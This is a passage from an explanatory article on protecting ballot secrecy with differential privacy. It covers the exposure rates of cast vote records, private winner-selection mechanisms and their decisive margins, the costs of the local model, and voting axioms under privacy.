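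The share of voters exposed varies by election. Releasing individual ballots from Maricopa's 2022 primary, which had fewer voters spread over as many precincts, would have exposed 0.33% of voters. Kuriwaki and colleagues estimate that precinct results from the 2020 presidential race in 47 states exposed 11,139 voters, or 0.0071%. In Pennsylvania, an analysis in Votebeat's *Election officials worry that Pennsylvania court rulings could compromise ballot secrecy* (2025) found that releasing mail ballots from four statewide elections could put the secrecy of about 10,000 out of 14.2 million votes at risk.

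Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has since ruled that cast vote records are public (Associated Press, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvanians Allowed to See Voter Information, Court Rules*, the court reasoned that the records don't reveal the contents of any single ballot. But in Maricopa, nearly 600 voters were alone in their group, so the records would have revealed everything on their ballots.

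These rates also leave out failures in how machines store the records. *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (Princeton CITP, 2026) describes a software flaw that made it possible to recover the order of nearly all in-person ballots in Georgia's May 2026 primary. Combined with other public records, that order could link many voters to their ballots. Brumback reports in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (2026) that many other places have installed an update that fixes the flaw, and that some states don't release the records needed to exploit it.

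### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to publish less about small groups. Nevada, New Mexico and Florida withhold details for groups below a threshold of five, ten or thirty votes, and Germany merges any precinct with fewer than 50 votes into another. Kuriwaki and colleagues calculate that hiding groups of five or fewer in Maricopa would have prevented 65% of the exposure. Preventing all of it would have required a threshold of 31, because all 31 in-person voters in one precinct chose Trump. That threshold would also have obscured the ballots of more than 11,000 people who were not exposed.

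It would be easier to deal with the rare ballots directly. Officials can report an accepted provisional ballot as an ordinary in-person vote and group federal-only ballots from the whole county together. Colorado combines and shuffles small batches of ballots, according to the Texas Tribune (2024).

Withholding detailed results makes it harder for outsiders to detect fraud. Kuriwaki and colleagues cite a field experiment in Afghanistan in which polling station managers manipulated counts much less when they knew that observers would photograph and publish their tallies. Officials can also still see that a group voted unanimously before they withhold its results. Larger precincts protect voters from officials too, so Kuriwaki and colleagues prefer to change how voters are grouped before an election.

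North Carolina adds undisclosed random amounts to some detailed results. The state warns that the apparent winner in these figures may not be the certified winner, and analysts cannot correct for the noise because the state has not published its method. After a 2024 primary with very low turnout, the State Board of Elections announced that it had removed precinct results from its website altogether (*To Protect the Secrecy of the Ballot in Second Primary*, 2024).

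Noise need not affect who wins. Kuriwaki and colleagues mention newer variants of differential privacy that keep the certified totals exact and randomise only the finer detail. Exact totals would answer the objection about close races, but they would still reveal Alice's vote to someone who knew every other vote. No election authority had adopted these methods when the paper appeared, and they would be harder to explain to voters than merging two precincts.

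## Announcing a winner privately when a trusted body counts the votes

The exponential mechanism selects the wrong winner mainly in close elections. Hillebrand and colleagues measure closeness by how many ballots would have to change to alter the result, which works for any voting rule. The winner's lead in votes is enough for plurality, but under the single transferable vote (STV) a candidate can win the last round comfortably after coming within a few ballots of elimination earlier.

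### Five rules and 55 ballots

They study five rules, which can disagree sharply. Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, asked students to pick a winner from 55 ballots over five choices. The University of Kentucky's *We Have a Winner!*, a worksheet with an election of the same size, uses these ballots:

| Voters | Ranking, from first to last |
|---|---|
| 18 | A, D, E, C, B |
| 12 | B, E, D, C, A |
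| 10 | C, B, E, D, A |
| 9 | D, C, E, B, A |
| 4 | E, B, D, C, A |
| 2 | E, C, D, B, A |

| Rule | How it chooses | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places wins. | A wins with 18 |
| Plurality with runoff | The two candidates with the most first places meet head to head, and each ballot counts for whichever of them it ranks higher. | B beats A by 37 to 18 |
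| STV | Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the next remaining candidate. | E, D and B go out, then C beats A by 37 to 18 |
| Condorcet | A candidate who beats every other head to head wins. | E wins, beating D by only 28 to 27 |
| Maximin | Each candidate's score is her worst head-to-head result, votes for minus votes against. The highest score wins. | E wins with a score of 1 |

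Borda would elect D, so every candidate wins under some rule. The Condorcet rule may elect nobody. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* gives an example with 39 voters in which A beats B 25 to 14, B beats C 27 to 12, and C beats A 26 to 13. A private mechanism must therefore be able to announce that there is no winner.

The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that must change to alter the outcome, where each changed ballot may become any other ranking. Suppose ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Under plurality, moving three of A's ballots to B produces a tie at 15, which A wins, so the margin is four. Under Condorcet and maximin, the margin is one, because a single voter can reverse the contest between D and E by moving D above E.

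Under STV the margin is two, although C wins the last round by 19 votes. If two of C's ten first-choice supporters put D first instead, C has 10 votes to D's 11 after E is eliminated, so C is eliminated next and B wins. Blom, Teague and colleagues give a real example in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*. In a 2011 election for the Australian seat of Balmain, reversing the last round would have required changing 1,239 ballots, but changing the winner by altering an earlier round would have required changing at most 388.

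A private mechanism has a decisive margin of τ (tau) at failure probability γ (gamma) if, for every profile with a margin of victory of at least τ, it announces the ordinary rule's outcome with probability at least 1 − γ. This guarantee does not apply to closer elections.

### One mechanism for every rule

Hillebrand and colleagues use the exponential mechanism. The true outcome scores 0, and every other outcome scores minus the margin of victory. If the margin is 20, every losing candidate scores −20.

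The sensitivity of this score is 1. Suppose first that two neighbouring profiles, x and y, have the same winner. If k changes can alter the outcome in x, then k + 1 can alter it in y, because one change turns y into x. The same holds with x and y swapped, so the two margins differ by at most 1, and so do the scores of the losing outcomes.

If x and y have different winners, say A and B, then each profile is one ballot away from a different outcome, so both margins are 1. A's score falls from 0 to −1, B's rises from −1 to 0, and everyone else's stays at −1, so again no score changes by more than 1.

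With m candidates and the possibility of no winner, there are m + 1 outcomes. The accuracy bound for the exponential mechanism says that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the chosen outcome scores within 2 ln((m + 1)/γ)/ε of the best. The best score is 0. If the margin is larger than this distance, every wrong outcome scores too low, and only the true one is left. Adding one ballot to ensure that the margin is strictly larger gives the decisive margin:

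τ = 2 ln((m + 1)/γ)/ε + 1.

For five candidates and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives a required margin of 13.8 ballots at ε = 1 and 128.9 at ε = 0.1, which round up to 14 and 129 because margins are whole numbers. The required margin does not depend on the number of voters, and doubling the number of candidates adds less than two ballots at ε = 1.

A fixed threshold matters less as the electorate grows. Xia's *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* shows that if voters choose their rankings independently from one distribution that gives every ranking some chance, the margin under a large class of rules is very likely to be of order √n or n, where n is the number of voters. At ε = 1, the decisive margin is 13 ballots. If two candidates are equally popular, the margin falls short of this nearly 20% of the time with 10,000 voters and about 2% of the time with a million.

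The mechanism is general, but it gives every losing candidate the same probability of being elected. In the 55-ballot election at ε = 1, leaving out the impossible "no winner" outcome, it elects the STV winner C with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 15%. Under plurality, it elects A with probability 65%. Using vote counts as scores, as in the earlier worked election, would raise that to 92%, because candidates far behind get less weight and A's lead in votes is larger than the margin. For five candidates and a 1% chance of failure, a margin of about eight ballots is enough with vote counts, compared with 14 with the general mechanism.

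Officials can publish a noisy margin to show that the result is reliable, but they cannot safely publish the exact one. Since one ballot changes the margin by at most 1, adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε makes the published margin ε-differentially private, and publishing it adds another ε to the total privacy loss. At ε = 1, the noise exceeds five ballots in either direction less than 1% of the time, so a published margin of 60 would be strong evidence that the mechanism had announced the right winner.

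### Why no mechanism can do much better

A better mechanism might need a smaller margin, but a packing argument limits how much smaller. The argument uses many profiles that are close together but have different, clear winners. A private mechanism's output probabilities cannot change much between nearby profiles, so it cannot announce a different winner with near certainty on each one.

For each of the m candidates, take a profile of 2t voters who all rank that candidate first. Under all five rules, a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first must win. Changing t − 1 ballots leaves that candidate with t + 1 of the 2t first places, which is a majority, so each profile has a margin of at least t. Any two of the profiles differ in only 2t ballots.

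Suppose that a mechanism has a decisive margin of t. On the profile where everyone prefers A, it announces A with probability at least 1 − γ. The other m − 1 candidates share what is left, so at least one of them, say B, has a probability of at most γ/(m − 1). If all 2t voters now switch to B, group privacy lets B's probability grow by a factor of at most e^(2tε). But B is now the unanimous favourite, and the mechanism must announce B with probability at least 1 − γ. Hence

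e^(2tε) × γ/(m − 1) ≥ 1 − γ, which gives t ≥ ln((m − 1)(1 − γ)/γ)/(2ε).

With five candidates and γ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 2.99 at ε = 1 and 29.9 at ε = 0.1, so the decisive margin of any private mechanism is at least 3 ballots at ε = 1 and 30 at ε = 0.1. (Hillebrand and colleagues' simplified formula, ln(0.4m/γ)/(2ε) rounded down, gives 2 and 26.) The best possible margin for these rules is therefore between 3 and 14 ballots at ε = 1, and between 30 and 129 at ε = 0.1. The lower and upper bounds both grow in proportion to ln(m/γ)/ε, so the general mechanism is optimal up to a constant factor.

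For plurality, the limit also applies to large electorates that are not unanimous. Each profile has only six voters at t = 3, but we can add a thousand first-place votes for every candidate to each profile. The favourite still leads by 2t, the margin is still at least t, and any two profiles still differ in 2t ballots, so the calculation is unchanged.

Some scoring rules can fail to elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first. Veto, for example, gives a point to every candidate whom a voter doesn't rank last. For these rules, Hillebrand and colleagues start from a profile in which every candidate appears equally often in each position, then move a chosen candidate from last to first on 2t ballots. Any two of the resulting profiles differ in at most 4t ballots, so a logarithmic lower bound also holds for these rules, with a smaller constant.

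### A rule that escapes

The logarithm of the number of candidates appears because profiles with different winners can be close together. A rule can avoid it by keeping such profiles apart. Hillebrand and colleagues construct a "near unanimity" rule with two fixed numbers, n₀ and τ₀, where n₀ is more than twice τ₀. A candidate wins if there are more than n₀ voters and at most τ₀ of them fail to rank her first. Otherwise, the rule declares a tie.

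Nearly every voter must switch to turn a victory for A into a victory for B, so the packing argument does not apply. An election can be close only to the boundary between a victory and a tie. A private mechanism adds noise to each candidate's count of first-place votes and applies the rule to the noisy counts. If n₀ is large enough, at most one candidate can be near the required number, since all the others together have few votes. With τ₀ at least of order (log m)/ε and suitably large electorates, the noise is very unlikely to raise any of the others to the required number.

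Only one noisy count then matters, however many candidates stand. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, a margin of roughly nine ballots is enough to keep the chance of failure to 1%. With 5,000 candidates, the general mechanism's guarantee would apply only from a margin of 28 ballots. Few electorates would adopt the rule, but it shows that having many possible winners does not by itself require a larger margin.

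### A shortcut for maximin

The general mechanism requires the margin of victory. For plurality, runoff, Condorcet and scoring rules, algorithms can compute it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Xia proved that the problem is NP-complete for maximin and STV, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For STV, even deciding whether a single ballot could change the winner is hard.

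For maximin, a substitute score solves the problem. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest maximin scores, which is easy to compute. Changing one ballot shifts any head-to-head margin by at most 2, because a vote for one candidate becomes a vote for the other. Each maximin score therefore changes by at most 2 and the gap by at most 4, so changing fewer than Δ/4 ballots cannot alter the winner. Xia shows that Δ/2 well-chosen changes always produce at least a tie. These changes use ballots that rank the winner above her strongest head-to-head opponent, and move the runner-up to first place and the winner to last. Breaking the tie may take one more change.

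Δ/4 is therefore at most the margin of victory and at least about half of it. Hillebrand and colleagues give every loser a score of −Δ/4. When the winner stays the same, one ballot changes this score by at most 1. When the winner changes, Δ is at most 4 both before and after, so the same bound holds. The decisive margin becomes 4 ln(m/γ)/ε + 2. For five candidates and γ = 0.01, that is 27 ballots at ε = 1 and 251 at ε = 0.1, about twice as many as would be needed if the scores used the exact margin.

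### Why private STV is hard to compute

Hillebrand and colleagues show that no such shortcut can work for STV unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Complexity theorists generally assume that NP is not contained in BPP. The difficulty comes from combining privacy with accuracy, since counting an STV election is easy, and so is choosing a winner privately if accuracy doesn't matter.

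Their theorem concerns mechanisms that meet two accuracy requirements. When the margin reaches C₁ ln(m)/ε, for some constant C₁, the mechanism must announce the right winner with a fixed positive probability. When the margin reaches some fixed power of m, it must be wrong with probability at most 1/m^C₃, where C₃ is a constant greater than 4C₁. The general mechanism can meet both requirements with suitable constants, but if the assumption about NP holds, no polynomial-time private mechanism can.

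The proof begins with elections whose margins are extremely hard to estimate. It encodes a logical formula as an STV election, with a pair of tied candidates for each variable. The early rounds eliminate one candidate from each pair, which sets that variable to true or false, and one altered ballot can break all the ties. If the resulting choices satisfy the formula, a rival overtakes the original winner. Otherwise, a large block of ballots passes to the original winner, who survives.

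Deciding whether any choice satisfies such a formula is NP-hard, so it is also hard to distinguish elections that one ballot could overturn from elections with a margin of nearly n. This holds for a gap of n^(1−ζ), where ζ is any positive constant. Earlier work had ruled out only approximations within a factor of 2.

Suppose a fast private mechanism met both accuracy requirements. We could then run it many times on one of these elections and check whether it ever announced a different winner.

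In a close election, about 4C₁ ln(m)/ε suitable changes to the ballots make the rival win by a large enough margin that the mechanism must announce her with probability at least 1 − γ. By group privacy, undoing those changes divides her probability by at most about m^(4C₁), so the mechanism must sometimes announce her on the original ballots too. In an election with a huge margin, each run announces the wrong winner with probability at most 1/m^C₃.

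Because C₃ is greater than 4C₁, about m^C₃/3 runs are enough to tell the cases apart. If the election is close, a different winner appears at least once with probability above two-thirds, while in the other case all the runs agree with probability at least two-thirds. The test takes polynomial time, so it would put an NP-hard problem in BPP. The argument depends on privacy because an ordinary STV count gives the same winner every time, so repeating it gives no information about the margin.

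The theorem does not rule out fast mechanisms that need larger margins. For example, officials could add Laplace noise to the tallies in every round and eliminate the candidate with the fewest noisy votes. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that if every tally is within η (eta) votes of the truth, this procedure can elect the wrong candidate only when the margin is at most m² + 2(m − 1)η. With five candidates, there are four rounds and 14 tallies. Dividing ε = 1 equally among the rounds requires noise of scale 8, which keeps all 14 tallies within 58 votes of the truth with probability 99%. The guarantee then starts at a margin of about 490 ballots, compared with 14 for the slow mechanism.

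### Margins in real elections

Margins can be quick to compute in actual elections, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Blom and colleagues computed exact margins for 29 American elections that used single-winner STV, also known as instant-runoff voting, and each took less than six seconds. Their algorithm searches the possible orders of elimination and discards groups of them when a lower bound shows that they would require too many vote changes. Minneapolis's 2013 mayoral election, which had 36 candidates, took just over a second.

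The smallest margin among the 29 elections was 35 ballots. At ε = 1 and γ = 0.01, even an election with 36 candidates requires a margin of 18 ballots, so the general mechanism would have announced the actual winner of each election with probability above 99%. At ε = 0.1, three elections had margins too small for the guarantee. The table shows those three and the next closest.

| Election | Candidates | Ballots cast | Margin | Decisive margin at ε = 0.1 | Chance of announcing the actual winner |
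|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen city council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 35 | 143 | 37% |
| Aspen mayor, 2009 | 5 | 2,544 | 89 | 129 | 96% |
| San Leandro mayor, 2010 | 7 | 23,494 | 116 | 135 | 98% |
| Berkeley council, district 7, 2010 | 4 | 4,862 | 364 | 126 | over 99.9999% |

Using this algorithm in a private mechanism would still require care, because privacy must hold for every possible profile, including those on which the search is slow. Blom and colleagues also tried 261 data sets from PrefLib, and ten had not finished after 30 minutes. For three of those ten, the upper and lower bounds on the margin were still between 22 and 789 votes apart. Officials could not simply replace the exact margin with a bound, because changing one ballot might move the bound by much more than 1, and the proof of privacy would then fail.

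The mechanism extends easily to STV elections that fill several seats, with each possible set of winners as an outcome. Ten candidates for three seats give 120 sets, which raises the decisive margin at ε = 1 and γ = 0.01 to only 20 ballots. However, the margins are harder to compute than for a single seat. In *Advances in STV Margin Computation*, Blom, Ek and colleagues (2026) report exact or near-exact values for many real elections, but their improved algorithm still provides only lower bounds for large two-seat Australian elections.

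## Voting when no one may see the true ballots

The small margins in the previous section depend on a trusted body that sees every true ballot and adds noise only at the end. In the local model nobody has that role. Each voter randomises her own ballot and sends only the result, so the people running the vote never learn what she really chose. A randomizer R, meaning a procedure that turns a ballot into a message, satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two ballots v and v′ and every possible message y,

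Pr[R(v) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(v′) = y].

The message is protected even with the voter's name attached. Wang, Du and colleagues recommend the local model for online votes with millions of participants in *Aggregating Votes with Local Differential Privacy* (2019). Secure multi-party computation can be slow at that scale, and it fails if the counter colludes with enough voters. They note that Google, Apple and Microsoft were already using the local model to collect data about their users.

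The oldest local method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to get honest answers to awkward survey questions. *Effects of Privacy-Inducing Noise on Welfare and Influence of Referendum Systems* (Evren and Vepakomma, 2024) describes a version for two candidates. Each ballot stays the same with probability ρ, and otherwise the result of a fair coin flip replaces it. The coin matches the true vote half the time, so the reported vote is true with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and ε equals ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). At ε = 1, ρ is about 0.46 and the reported vote is true with probability of about 0.73. If someone who had no idea how Alice would vote intercepts her reported vote for A, they should now be 73% sure that she supports A.

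With m candidates, the voter names her true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1) and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + m − 1). With five candidates and ε = 1, she names her true choice about 40% of the time and each of the others about 15% of the time.

### A million noisy ballots

Suppose a million people vote on A against B at ε = 1, and 510,000 of them support A. On average 504,600 messages will name A, so randomisation shrinks a lead of 20,000 votes to about 9,200. To undo this, officials subtract the 268,900 messages for A that they would expect if nobody supported A, then divide by 0.462. The division also enlarges the random error. The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269), or 443, for the number of messages naming A and about 960 for the corrected count.

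The wrong candidate wins if this error exceeds the margin of victory, the number of ballots that would have to differ to change the winner. A normally distributed error is more than 2.33 standard deviations too low 1% of the time, so a 1% failure rate requires a margin of about 2,200 ballots. A trusted counter using the general mechanism needs a margin of about 12.

| Voters | Trusted counter, ε = 1 | Local model, ε = 1 | Trusted counter, ε = 0.1 | Local model, ε = 0.1 |
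|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 22 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 10,000 | 12 | 223 | 107 | 2,325 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 2,232 | 107 | 23,254 |

In the local model with 100 voters and ε = 0.1, even a unanimous favourite would lose about 31% of the time. In a large electorate, the lead a candidate needs for a reliable win is a small share of the vote. At ε = 1, a candidate with 50.3% of a million votes is almost certain to win.

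In a simple majority vote between two candidates, officials can skip the correction because it never changes who is ahead. They need it for other thresholds. If 70% of voters support a motion that requires two-thirds, only about 59% of the messages will be in favour at ε = 1. Officials who compared that uncorrected share with the two-thirds threshold would reject the motion almost every time.

### Why the cost grows with the electorate

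In the local model, every voter adds noise to their own ballot, whereas a trusted counter adds noise only once. Most of the voters' independent errors cancel, but the error left in the count has a standard deviation proportional to √n, where n is the number of voters. A better randomizer can reduce the constant factor, but Hillebrand and colleagues prove that none can remove the √n, even with two candidates and many rounds of questions from officials to voters.

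The proof treats the election as a guessing game. Suppose each of a million voters independently supports A with the same probability, either 50.5% or 49.5%, and we must infer which it is from the voters' messages, sent at ε = 0.1. In the first case A gets about 505,000 votes, give or take 500, and almost certainly wins. But each message reports the voter's true preference with probability only 52.5%, so the expected number of messages for A is 500,250, with the same spread. The majority of messages therefore favours the wrong candidate about 31% of the time.

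A mechanism that was reliable at much smaller margins would nearly always win this game. But a 2019 theorem by Joseph and colleagues shows that any local protocol needs on the order of 1/(ε²α²) voters to tell apart two cases in which the probability of supporting A differs by α. With n voters, a difference of order 1/(ε√n) can therefore go undetected. That difference produces a margin of order √n/ε, so no local protocol can have a decisive margin much below this. The proof requires ε to be below some constant, because otherwise the two cases would be so close that chance variation in the true votes could decide the winner.

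A trusted counter's fixed threshold matters less as the electorate grows, but the local threshold never becomes negligible because it grows as fast as the typical margin between equally popular candidates. If every voter flips a fair coin, the standard deviation of the margin is 0.5√n, while the local threshold at ε = 1 is 2.23√n. Evren and Vepakomma find that, in this case, the probability that the messages and the true votes have the same winner falls towards 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π as the electorate grows. This limit is 65% at ε = 1 and 52% at ε = 0.1.

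### One round of messages or several

With more than two candidates, the decisive margin also depends on the voting rule and on whether officials can ask further questions after seeing the first replies. The table gives Hillebrand and colleagues' bounds on this margin for m candidates. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε and the failure probability. In the entry for STV, c is a positive constant.

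| Rule | One round: at least | One round: achieved | Several rounds: at least | Several rounds: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | √n | √n | √n | √n |
| Plurality with runoff | m√n | m√n | √n | √n |
| Condorcet | m√n | m√n | √n | √(mn) |
| Maximin | m√n | m√n | √n | m√n |
| STV | the smaller of n/m and 2^(c√m) × √n | 2^(m/2) × √n | √n | m²√n |

With a trusted counter, all five rules need a margin of order log m.

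A single round requires more noise because each voter must report everything that officials might need later. In these protocols, a voter writes her ballot as a list of numbers and randomises the whole list at once, using a method by Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright. She treats the list as a vector and sends a random vector that is more likely to point into the same half of space as hers than into the opposite half. The noise on each number is proportional to the length of the true vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

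For plurality, the list has a 1 for the voter's favourite and zeros elsewhere. Its Euclidean length is 1 however many candidates stand, so extra candidates add only a logarithmic factor. Condorcet and maximin need every head-to-head result, so the list has an entry of 1 or −1 for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and its length is roughly proportional to m. A runoff that questions voters only once also needs all the pairs, because the finalists are not yet known. If officials can question voters twice, they first collect favourites and then ask only about the two finalists.

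STV is much worse in a single round. The tallies after each elimination depend on which candidates remain, so every voter must report her favourite within every set of two or more candidates. With m candidates, there are 2^m − m − 1 such sets. With several rounds, officials ask only about the remaining candidates, but they must divide the privacy budget ε among m − 1 rounds, which multiplies the noise in each round by about m − 1.

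| Candidates | Pairs to report | Noise for all pairs | Sets to report for STV | Noise for all sets | Noise for STV in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 26 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 6.7 | 1,013 | 32 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 14 | 1,048,555 | 1,024 | 19 |

The noise figures are approximate multiples of the noise on a plurality tally. Errors can also accumulate from one elimination to the next, which adds the second factor of m to the bound for several rounds. Even polynomial growth can make the required margin large. Suppose a million voters choose among five candidates at ε = 1 and use plain randomized response in each round. All the tallies are within about 27,000 votes of the truth with 99% probability, and the guarantee starts at a margin of about 216,000 ballots. The comparable procedure with a trusted counter needed a margin of about 490.

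For Condorcet, officials can hold a knockout tournament. They pair the candidates, hold all the contests in a round at once, and keep the winners. After about log₂ m rounds, one candidate is left, and a final round checks her against everyone else. No round has more than m − 1 contests, so the list's length is at most about √m. The protocol divides ε equally among its rounds, so the number of rounds must be small. Eliminating one candidate at a time would leave only about ε/m for each round and lose the whole advantage. Even with the tournament, the noise on a contest falls below the single-round figure only when there are well over a hundred candidates.

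### Why one round cannot be cheap

The lower bounds for one round rely on officials being able to reuse the messages. Suppose each person has a list of yes-or-no attributes, and we want to know, for every pair of attributes, how many people have both. Hillebrand and colleagues encode each person's attributes in two rankings, so that the head-to-head result between two candidates depends on how many people have both corresponding attributes. Officials collect the randomised rankings once. For any pair, they can then add made-up ballots favouring one candidate, recount, and see how many it takes to change the winner.

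An accurate single-round voting protocol would therefore reveal all of these counts accurately, but Edmonds, Nikolov and Ullman proved in 2020 that no single-round local method can do that. For STV, the made-up ballots can also determine which candidates are eliminated early, which extends the method to large groups of attributes and gives the exponential bound. The argument fails with several rounds, because voters' later replies depend on the earlier count, and each new count would need new replies.

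These proofs apply only to protocols that almost never fail. For Condorcet, maximin and runoff, the failure probability must be at most of order 1/(m²n²), or about one in 10^14 with ten candidates and a million voters. This restriction seems minor, because officials could run a less reliable protocol many times, giving each run a share of ε, and announce the most frequent winner. The number of runs grows only logarithmically as the target failure rate falls.

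Less is known about protocols with several rounds. Nobody has proved that their margin must grow with the number of candidates, and for maximin nobody has found a protocol in which extra rounds help. Existing techniques for proving such lower bounds need a huge number of possible outputs, but an election with m candidates has only m possible winners. For STV in one round, the exponent could be anywhere between order √m and m/2.

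### Scored ballots and fraud

Earlier papers on local voting measured other things. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate every candidate's average score under scoring rules such as Borda. The simplest method adds Laplace noise to each score on the ballot. With five candidates, changing a Borda ballot can move its scores by up to 12 points in total, so at ε = 1 the noise has scale 12, while the true scores run from 0 to 4. In their example, a ballot of 2, 3, 4, 1 and 0 points becomes 26.6, −45.2, 6.3, −7.3 and −1.5.

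Wang and colleagues proposed two alternatives, weighted sampling and the additive mechanism. In weighted sampling, a voter picks one position in her ranking at random and reports, with noise, which candidate holds it. She is more likely to pick positions whose points are far from the middle value. With five candidates under Borda, she picks first or last place with probability 1/3 each, second or fourth with probability 1/6 each, and never third. This halves the bound on the squared error for Borda. In the additive mechanism, she reports a random set of candidates, and sets with more points are more likely. The error bound then grows with the fourth power of the number of candidates instead of the fifth. In experiments, the new methods cut the estimation error by about half on average. These results are hard to compare with the 2026 bounds because Wang and colleagues did not give a margin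 above which the right candidate wins.

They also pointed out that local noise lets fraud do more damage. An ordinary Borda ballot for five candidates carries ten points, but a ballot with Laplace noise can carry any number, so one fraudulent vote can do unlimited damage. The two alternatives limit the damage. A cheat who controls her own device can also choose the message it sends, and nobody can tell that message from an honest one.

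Randomized response has the same weakness. An honest supporter of A adds one vote to A's corrected lead on average. Someone who skips the randomization and always sends A adds 2.2 votes at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, 500 cheaters therefore count for as much as 10,000 honest supporters. Cheaters give up their own privacy, but people who want to swing a vote may not mind. If a trusted counter adds the noise instead, voters cannot cheat this way.

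### Influence and welfare

Noise could also favour some voters over others, or make a good voting rule worse than its rivals. Evren and Vepakomma show that randomized response does neither in a two-candidate vote if the true votes are independent fair coin flips. They define a voter's influence as the probability that switching her vote changes the result. For noisy votes, they keep everyone else's message fixed, randomise hers once for each way she might have voted, and define her influence as the probability that the two messages lead to different results. This is (1 + ρ²)/2 times her original influence under any rule, even one that gives voters unequal influence, so if Alice had more influence than Bob before, she still does.

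This measure is a little misleading at high privacy levels. At ε = 0 the messages are pure coin flips and nobody's vote matters, yet the formula leaves every voter with half her original influence, because two coin flips differ half the time. If we instead measure influence by how much a voter's switch changes a candidate's chance of winning, then under majority voting her influence is multiplied by ρ, which reduces it to 46% of its original value at ε = 1 and to zero at ε = 0. The ordering of voters by influence stays the same.

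Evren and Vepakomma measure welfare by the number of voters who agree with the result minus the number who disagree, averaged over all possible votes. Randomized response multiplies this welfare by ρ for every voting rule, so it doesn't change which rule is best. With an odd number of voters, that rule is majority voting. Without noise, a majority vote among 1,000,001 people pleases on average about 798 more of them than it disappoints. At ε = 1, the difference is about 369, and the wrong candidate wins about 35% of the time, mostly when the vote is so close that few people lose out overall.

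Ranking the voting rules by accuracy alone would give a different order. If one voter is a dictator, the noisy result matches her true choice 73% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 65% for majority voting in a large electorate. A rule that requires unanimity is even more accurate, because its result is almost always no. These comparisons assume an evenly divided electorate, but most real electorates lean one way.

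### Noisy polls as a defence

Local privacy can also protect an election whose ballots officials count exactly. *Local Differential Privacy Meets Computational Social Choice* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who wants a certain candidate to win or tie under plurality and can stop chosen people from voting. If pre-election polls reveal how everyone will vote, the attacker knows whom to target. In the paper's model, people randomise their answers to pollsters but cast true ballots, so the defence does not affect the count. The attacker knows each candidate's overall support, but only a noisy answer for each person.

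Suppose 550,000 people support B and 450,000 support A, and an attacker wants A to tie. With accurate polls, the attacker needs to keep only 100,000 supporters of B from voting. At ε = 1, only 77% of those who tell pollsters they support B really do, so some of the people the attacker stops are A's own supporters. The attacker must then stop about 186,000 people, or about 297,000 at ε = 0.5.

Below a certain ε, the polls become useless to the attacker. For randomized response, Tao and colleagues put this threshold at ln(leader's support / favoured candidate's support), provided every rival has more support than the favoured candidate. With A at 45% and B at 55%, it is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Below that, even people who say they support A are more likely to support B, so the attacker cannot find any group in which A leads and can produce a tie only by stopping everyone from voting. Reducing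 ε further gives respondents more privacy but adds no protection against this attack. The threshold is higher for a weaker candidate, at about 1.39 for one with 10% support against a leader's 40%.

In simulated elections with 100 million voters, Tao and colleagues found that a 99.9% chance of success cost at most 10% more on average than a 0.1% chance. Adding Laplace noise to the candidate's number on a list and rounding the result gave more protection than randomized response at the same nominal ε. The comparison is not quite fair, because with two candidates and a nominal ε of 1, the rounded answers satisfy ε = 0.83.

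The defence depends on people randomising once and giving every pollster the same answer, because an attacker could average out noise that was fresh each time. It also assumes the attacker has no other information about individuals. Party registration or a home address can predict someone's vote better than a noisy poll answer, and randomising the polls does not hide that information.

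## Which standards for a good voting rule survive privacy

A private mechanism will reliably agree with an ordinary voting rule when the margin is decisive. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, more often judge a rule by general properties called axioms. One axiom, for example, is that an option must never win if every voter prefers the same alternative to it.

If a trusted body counts the true ballots, a private rule can fully satisfy some axioms. It can treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and it can ensure that moving a candidate up a ballot never lowers her chance of winning, a test that ordinary STV fails. These axioms only compare probabilities. Privacy conflicts with axioms that require a candidate to win with certainty or never to win.

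### Why the exact standards fail

In *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy*, Li and colleagues propose weaker versions of several such axioms for voters who rank m candidates. Besides the Condorcet winner, they consider the Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every rival head to head.

| Standard | Exact version | Approximate version |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet criterion | A Condorcet winner wins for certain. | Her chance is at least α (alpha) times each rival's. |
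| Condorcet loser criterion | A Condorcet loser never wins. | Each rival's chance is at least η (eta) times hers. |
| Pareto efficiency | If every voter ranks A above B, B never wins. | A's chance is at least β (beta) times B's. |
| SD-efficiency | No other lottery is at least as good for every voter and better for some. | No other lottery is better for every voter by more than a set factor. |

SD stands for stochastic dominance, a way to compare two lotteries when we know only how a voter ranks the candidates. One lottery is at least as good for her as another if, for every k, it gives at least as high a chance of electing one of her top k candidates. If she ranks A, B, C, a 50-50 lottery between A and B is better for her than a 50-50 lottery between A and C. But we cannot compare the lottery between A and C with electing B for certain, because that depends on how strongly she prefers A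 to B and B to C.

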